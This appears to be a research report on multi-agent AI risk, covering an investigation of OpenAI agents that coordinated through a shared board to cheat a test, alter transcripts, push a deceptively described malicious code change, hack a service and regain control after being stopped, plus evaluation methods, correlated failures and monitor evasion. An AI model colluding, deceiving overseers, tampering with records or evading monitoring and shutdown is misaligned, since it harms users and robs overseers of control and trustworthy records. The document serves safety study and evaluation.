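The last change addresses the agents' motives, while the others limit what agents can do if that training fails.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Activity on the board then fell steeply. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended the runs, but don't know which. A week later, agents running on a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain control of the service. Stopping a group of agents therefore has to include clearing its shared storage.

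### How the investigators reconstructed events

Wijk and colleagues spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They had 1.2 million entries from the main board, which broke down into the 70,000 messages and files. They eventually also had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning, many of which ran to millions of tokens. If each transcript had only one million, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work, to read them all.

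The investigators' first problem was incomplete data. OpenAI initially gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. To find out what was missing, the investigators drew random messages from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They found the author of only 3 of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI later repeated the check on about 300 messages and traced a quarter of them.

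For the final visit, OpenAI used a simpler search that picked out every agent whose transcript mentioned the board. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action and another 6 to a likely author. From the larger set, they learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of the agent coordinating much of the work, not a stage of a group project as they had thought. They also discovered that agents had altered small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts.

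The transcripts did not record when individual actions happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They checked the method by hiding known times and predicting them. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours, in a period with few clock readings. An error that large could make an action appear to come before the assignment that caused it.

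### When subagents do the investigating

The investigators had so much text to analyze that they had little choice but to delegate to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed large trees of subagents. They spent an estimated $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, too much for three people to check properly. For some searches, the investigators had no time to read most of the results.

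The analysis contained serious errors. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A search for altered records missed those altered by the agent that had founded the board. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

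The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, accepted the board as an authority, as the attackers had, and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

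GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, so the analysts were copies of some of the agents they investigated. The investigators found no sign that the analysts lied, but say they might have missed it. A model from another developer could have analysed a sample of the same transcripts, and people could then have read the cases where the two analyses disagreed.

### A procedure for investigators

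The experience suggests the following order of work:

1. Stop the agents and cut off their access, then copy the shared storage and transcripts before anyone cleans up. OpenAI saved the main board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough control to alter it, so the investigators could not rule out changes.
2. Collect messages from every place where agents could leave them, including file names, public websites and other services.
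3. Gather the transcripts of every agent that used those places, whether or not it did anything wrong. Then trace 100 random messages back to their authors to see how much is missing.
4. Draw two maps, one of who started whom and one of who gave work to whom. For each assignment, record whether the recipient acted on it and what it passed on.
5. Read a random sample of agents as well as the most striking cases. Include agents that refused and agents with the same task that never joined, since they show what made the difference.
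6. Let AI agents search and sort, but require an exact quotation and its location for every claim. Have people check the important claims against the original, and test the analysts on transcripts with known misconduct.
7. State which records are missing or altered, and which explanations nobody has tested.

The fifth step is the easiest to skip. Most of the evidence about motives in July comes from agents that joined the attack. Investigators can describe the reasons the attackers gave, but without a comparable group that stayed out, they can't tell how common those reasons were among agents that did nothing wrong.

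In the 20-module audit, a similar failure might begin when the copy for module 7 can't open a file and leaves a note in a temporary folder. The copy for module 12 finds the note, opens the file with its own permissions and posts the contents. The launch record would list both copies as subagents of the same orchestrator but show no contact between them. The log of opened files would show that both had used the folder.

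With only 26 copies, the company would not need AI analysts to investigate, because one person could read everything the copies wrote in roughly 13 hours, at about half an hour per transcript. An investigator should do that before relying on summaries, starting with the note in the temporary folder and then reading the transcript of every copy that opened it.

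## Assessing the added capability and risk before release

OpenAI launched every ExploitGym agent to work alone, so the test could not measure what 1,200 of them could do together. To learn this before release, a developer has to deliberately test groups of copies and estimate how much more a group can achieve than one copy, and how likely the group is to cause harm that tests of one copy would miss.

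### Separating the copies from the tokens

Ten copies usually get ten times as many tokens as one, and the extra tokens alone could explain a higher score. An evaluator can separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of delegation by running the same tasks in four ways. The scores here are made up for illustration.

| Set-up | Token limit | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 1 million | 50% |
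| One agent with the group's total | 10 million | 61% |
| Ten copies that can't communicate | 1 million each | 64% |
| Ten copies that can brief and message one another | 1 million each | 72% |

In this example, extra tokens account for 11 points. Spreading them over ten fresh contexts adds 3, and letting the copies instruct each other adds 8 more. A developer that ran only the first and last set-ups would attribute all 22 points to the copies, which is twice the 11 points they add over a single agent with the same token budget.

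The third set-up needs a rule for turning ten answers into one. Counting a task as solved when any copy solves it is fair only if the user could recognise the right answer, for instance by running a test. For work that must be divided, researchers can assign each copy a part in advance, as Anthropic did in its vulnerability search. Evaluators should also report how many tokens each set-up used. If the single agent stops after 2 million of its 10 million tokens, the comparison favours the group, so the software should prompt the agent to continue.

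A test that is too easy hides the difference between the set-ups. If one agent already solves 95 percent of the tasks, copies can add at most 5 percentage points, however useful they would be on harder work.

### When the set-up is the weak part

A group of copies may score low because the model can't coordinate them, or because the software gave it a poor way to do so. ARC's GPT-4 trial could not distinguish between these causes, and the small token budgets in the Google study also put its teams at a disadvantage.

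One solution is to add a set-up in which a person plans the split and writes the briefs. The experiment with GPT-5.2 showed that hints on how to divide a problem can raise a score considerably. A similarly large gain in this set-up would show that the copies can do the work and that the model's planning is limiting the score. A customer could then get the same capability by supplying a better plan, or the developer could train the model to plan better, so the risk assessment should use the higher score.

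Evaluators should try several set-ups and report the best, but choose it on one set of tasks and measure it on another. Otherwise, its high score may just be luck. They also need to repeat the test for each new model. In its fantasy game experiment, Anthropic tried a general prompt, a prompt with fixed roles and one that put a chief executive in charge. The choice of prompt had little effect on how the agents coordinated, and changing the model had a much larger one.

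### How copies of Claude Opus 5 performed

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports tests of two kinds of group, both made up of copies of the model. In one, five or ten agents all saw the full task and could message one another. In the other, a lead agent could start any number of subagents, which saw only the lead's instructions. Every agent had a limit of 1 million tokens.

On BrowseComp, the ten-agent team scored 93.6 percent, 3.1 points more than the best single agent. This cut failures by about a third, from 9.5 to 6.4 percent. The lead agent with subagents scored 2.8 points more than a single agent with 10 million tokens, the same total token limit as the ten-agent team. The tests therefore included close equivalents of the second and fourth set-ups in the table. They did not include ten copies working without communication, so the improvement may have come from running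 ten fresh searches rather than from teamwork.

The difference in speed was much larger. The ten-agent team was 5.9 times as fast as the single agent with 10 million tokens, and the five-agent team was 5.6 times as fast. Doubling the team from five agents to ten therefore saved little time.

Anthropic also tested groups on ProgramBench, where agents have to rebuild a program from its compiled form and its documentation. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent took. The lead agent with subagents had the highest final score. Anthropic attributes the time saved to working in parallel and using more tokens.

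Anthropic estimated these times by calculating how long each agent would take from its tokens and tool use, then using the slowest agent's time for the whole group. If waiting for a message doesn't count as tool use, this method underestimates the time teams take when their agents have to take turns. The scores come from a pre-release version without its safety classifiers, so Anthropic recommends using them only to compare the set-ups.

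Speed can matter more than the final score when someone is trying to stop the agents, and an evaluator who measures only scores would miss it. Anderson argues that running agents in parallel lets an attacker do more before defenders respond. Suppose an attack would take one agent 30 hours and the defenders need six hours to notice and react. They would stop the single agent well before it finished, but a team 5.6 times as fast would finish in about 5.4 hours.

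### One expected harmful act

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of a harmful act, such as deleting a customer's backups. The expected number of harmful acts is

1,000 × 0.001 = 1

whether or not the copies influence one another. If they act independently, the chance of at least one harmful act is

1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632

or about 63 percent, while the chance of 50 or more is less than 1 in 10^65. If the copies are fully correlated, something in their shared context sets off all of them or none. There is then a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 act and a 99.9 percent chance that nothing happens.

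Real copies probably fall in between. Suppose half the risk comes from independent lapses and half from a planted comment in code that every copy reads. The comment appears in 0.1 percent of the whole group's runs and gives each copy a 50 percent chance of acting on it.

| How the copies behave | Expected acts | Chance of at least one | Chance of 50 or more | Chance that a second copy acts if one has |
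|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1 | 63% | Almost zero | 0.1% |
| Half the risk from a shared trigger | 1 | 39% | 0.1% | 25% |
| Fully correlated | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100% |

A developer that tests one copy at a time would find an average failure rate of 0.1 percent in all three cases. The developer couldn't tell from that average whether to expect an occasional accident or, very rarely, hundreds of harmful acts at once.

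Which case is worst depends on the harm. If a single act is a disaster, independent copies are the most dangerous because one of them will probably act. But suppose people can repair the damage from fewer than 50 acts, so each does one unit of damage, while 50 or more do 10,000 units in total because repairs can't keep up. The expected damage is then about 1 unit with independent copies and about 10 in the other two cases.

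Published failure rates are usually averages of this kind. When Anthropic monitored Opus 5's internal use, it found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of completions (single model outputs). If 1,000 copies produced 200 completions each, that rate would allow for up to 20 such attempts. They could be unrelated lapses spread over a month, or 20 copies reacting to the same obstacle within an hour.

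A developer can tell these cases apart by running groups of copies and recording how often a second copy misbehaves when one already has. It should vary the situation as well as the number of copies. If 3,000 runs in 3,000 different situations contain no harmful act, the true rate is probably below 0.1 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 3,000 copies face only ten situations, and copies in the same situation always behave alike, finding no harmful act provides only as much evidence as ten tests. The share of situations that trigger harm could still be as high as 26 percent.

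Tests should also vary the size of the group. According to the City St George's announcement *More is different when AI agents work together, study suggests*, safety evaluations almost always test one agent alone, and the few that test groups use one fixed size. The study it announces, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026), examines how a group's size affects its behaviour. In the wiki experiment, large groups of copies colluded more than predicted from results with pairs, so a test with five copies may be a poor guide to a system with 500.

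### More room to run agents

The number of copies that developers can run is growing quickly. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li estimates that capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

If the number of copies rose from 1,000 to 4,600 and each was as reliable as before, the expected number of harmful acts would rise from 1 to 4.6. If the copies failed independently, the chance of at least one harmful act would rise from 63 to 99 percent. To keep the expected number at 1, the developer would have to reduce each copy's failure rate from 0.1 to about 0.022 percent. If failures were fully correlated, the chance of a failure would stay at 0.1 percent, but all 4,600 copies would fail together.

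Developers may use some of their capacity for longer tasks or leave it idle, so capacity alone doesn't determine how many agents are running. Still, a safety assessment that assumes a certain number of copies can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

### Tests in system cards and safety frameworks

Anderson's list of group tests in system cards was incomplete. *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) reports that Anthropic had already tested Opus 4.5 on searches in which it directed Haiku, Sonnet or Opus subagents. Only the Opus subagents were copies of the model directing them.

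Both cards use these tests to measure capability, but Vending-Bench Arena also shows how the model behaves. In that simulation, Claude formed cartels, lied, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. However, the agents there run competing businesses, while an orchestrator and its copies are supposed to work for the same user. Good behaviour in the simulation would therefore be weak evidence that a delegation tree is safe.

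Research outside system cards comes closer to assessing this risk. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind test in which 100 agents, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematics problems with shared channels, and cheating emerged in the group. A developer could run a similar test before each release, with and without shared channels, to find out how much the communication contributes.

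Developers' release frameworks still start by assessing individual models. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, the first step is to test each model's capabilities on its own. The group tests of Opus 5 are in a separate chapter on general capabilities, and no heading in the alignment chapter refers to groups.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a section headed "Limited opportunity for collusion" and discusses limits on how misalignment could spread. In July, a Mythos 5 agent in UK AISI's tests found such an opportunity in public messages, which later agents read and used. An assessment that relies on limited opportunity therefore has to cover public websites and shared storage as well as official messaging tools.

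Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) addresses groups of agents more directly. Its companion report on managing agent risks includes "Multi-Agent Stability" among its principles for testing and deployment. Developers can use such a principle to identify what to examine, but they also need to decide which result would stop a release.

### Does safety carry over to a group?

Anderson argues that evidence that each agent is safe often doesn't establish that the group is safe, because a group can lack a safety property that all its members have. Anderson also quotes Hammond and colleagues, who warned in 2025 that groups could develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual".

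The off-switch theorem proves that safety can fail to carry over from a single model to a group. The AI Organizations experiments found this in practice, though much less on most tasks with a newer model. This evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a safe model always forms a safe group, but it doesn't show how often current models fail in this way.

It is also unclear whether the group in the Hugging Face incident made agents behave worse or mainly brought together agents that were already misbehaving. Anderson notes that agents probably found the message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

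Alternatively, most of the effect may come from using more tokens. The evidence on capability, including Anthropic's vulnerability search and the small gain in score for ten copies of Opus 5, supports this view fairly well. The evidence on conduct also gives it some support, since a lone Luna agent usually repeated a cheat when it appeared as the agent's own earlier work. If so, developers could learn much of what they need by testing one agent with a very large token budget and a long record of its own work.

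Testing one agent can't show what happens when hundreds act in the same hour, or whether copies ignore an objection or accept a false order from another agent. Anderson adds that coordination may help more in a real attack than in a search for separate flaws, because one agent can prompt another to look for the weakness that would complete the attack.

### Do groups drift towards ambitious goals?

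Anderson also argues that groups of agents acting outside human control will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The argument loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on the risk of agent swarms taking over indirectly. It relies on how groups form, how their goals change and which groups survive.

An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power and access, so it has more reason to recruit others. Suppose 1 percent of agents have such a goal and each is ten times as likely as the rest to start a group. Their share of the groups would be

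(0.01 × 10) / (0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.092

or about 9 percent, even if no agent changed its goal. Within a group, a new goal that calls for more influence may then spread further because its holders try harder to spread it. Finally, shutdowns and other disruptions remove groups that give up easily, leaving the more persistent ones.

The July incident supports some of this, since the agents sought help when they were stuck and rebuilt their message board after losing it. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models* quotes Alex Mallen, a Redwood Research safety researcher who wasn't involved in the investigation and who was surprised by the agents' altruism. Mallen would not have expected it a year earlier. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also concerned that improvised communication could make it easier for agents to develop misaligned goals.

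But the group never became more ambitious. As Anderson acknowledges, it kept trying to get the answers to its test. Even an agent with a modest goal has good reason to ask for help when its task is impossible. The incident therefore shows that groups can form and persist, but not that ambitious goals have an advantage within them.

Researchers could test for that advantage by giving a few agents in a contained group harmless goals that need different amounts of computing power. They would tell each of these agents to mention its goal equally often, then count how many others adopt it. If the more demanding goals still spread further, the argument would be much better supported. If they spread further only when agents can choose how often to promote them, limiting messages might be enough to stop the drift.

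### Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is more reassuring about current models. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* summarises its argument that these models have little ability to plan or carry out misconduct without leaving evidence. A model would probably need several attempts to cause serious harm. Many of those attempts would occur where Anthropic's monitoring runs, and the monitors would probably catch at least one. Anthropic could then limit the damage.

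Correlation matters for this argument as well. If monitors have an independent 30 percent chance of catching each attempt, the chance of catching at least one of ten is

1 − 0.7^10 = 0.97

or 97 percent. But if ten copies all use the same disguise, and the monitor recognises either all ten or none, the chance remains 30 percent. Timing matters too. Ten attempts over ten weeks give people time to react to the first alert, while ten attempts in one minute may all be over before anyone reads it.

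thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that Anthropic would notice in time. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents in which they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review, prompted by the events at OpenAI. The three incidents amount to about 0.002 percent of the total, another case where a very low average rate includes serious failures.

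The Risk Report's definition of misalignment also makes groups of agents harder to assess. Under this definition, a single computation by a model is misaligned if a fully informed, reasonable person would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. thezvi relays an objection from the AI researcher Nate Soares that an agent could start subagents carelessly and end up with a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. The Risk Report would class this as a mistake, and its misalignment threat model excludes mistakes.

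Anthropic calculates total risk by adding up the expected harm from all misaligned computations. The sum is correct by definition, but evaluators can't estimate a copy's expected harm by testing it alone if that harm depends on what other copies do. In the earlier example, a deletion by one copy does one unit of damage by itself but contributes to 10,000 units when at least 49 other copies do the same. Evaluators therefore need to estimate the chance of many copies acting together as well as the average harm from one copy.

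Anthropic rated the alignment risk as very low in its July card for Opus 5, but raised the rating to low in a later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes a similar reservation about an unreleased model, that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer captured improvements in capability. These tests would therefore also be a poor way to measure what copies of that model add.

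Anderson finds Anthropic's assessment of present risks broadly reasonable, but thinks it underestimates the chance that many copies will fail at the same time. A single codebase could cause hundreds of agents that read it to fail, even if none of them has a lasting goal of its own or has contacted another. Evidence that models don't pursue hidden goals across many contexts would not rule this out.

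A developer could measure this risk in a closed test environment. It would write a file telling the reader to take a harmless but forbidden action, start 100 copies that all read the file at the same time, and leave the normal monitoring on. It would record when the first alert arrived and how many copies had acted before the software stopped the rest. It could then repeat the test with different instructions and group sizes. If 40 copies regularly acted before the software stopped the others, the developer would need to stagger the copies' start times, give them less access or respond to alerts automatically before releasing the system.
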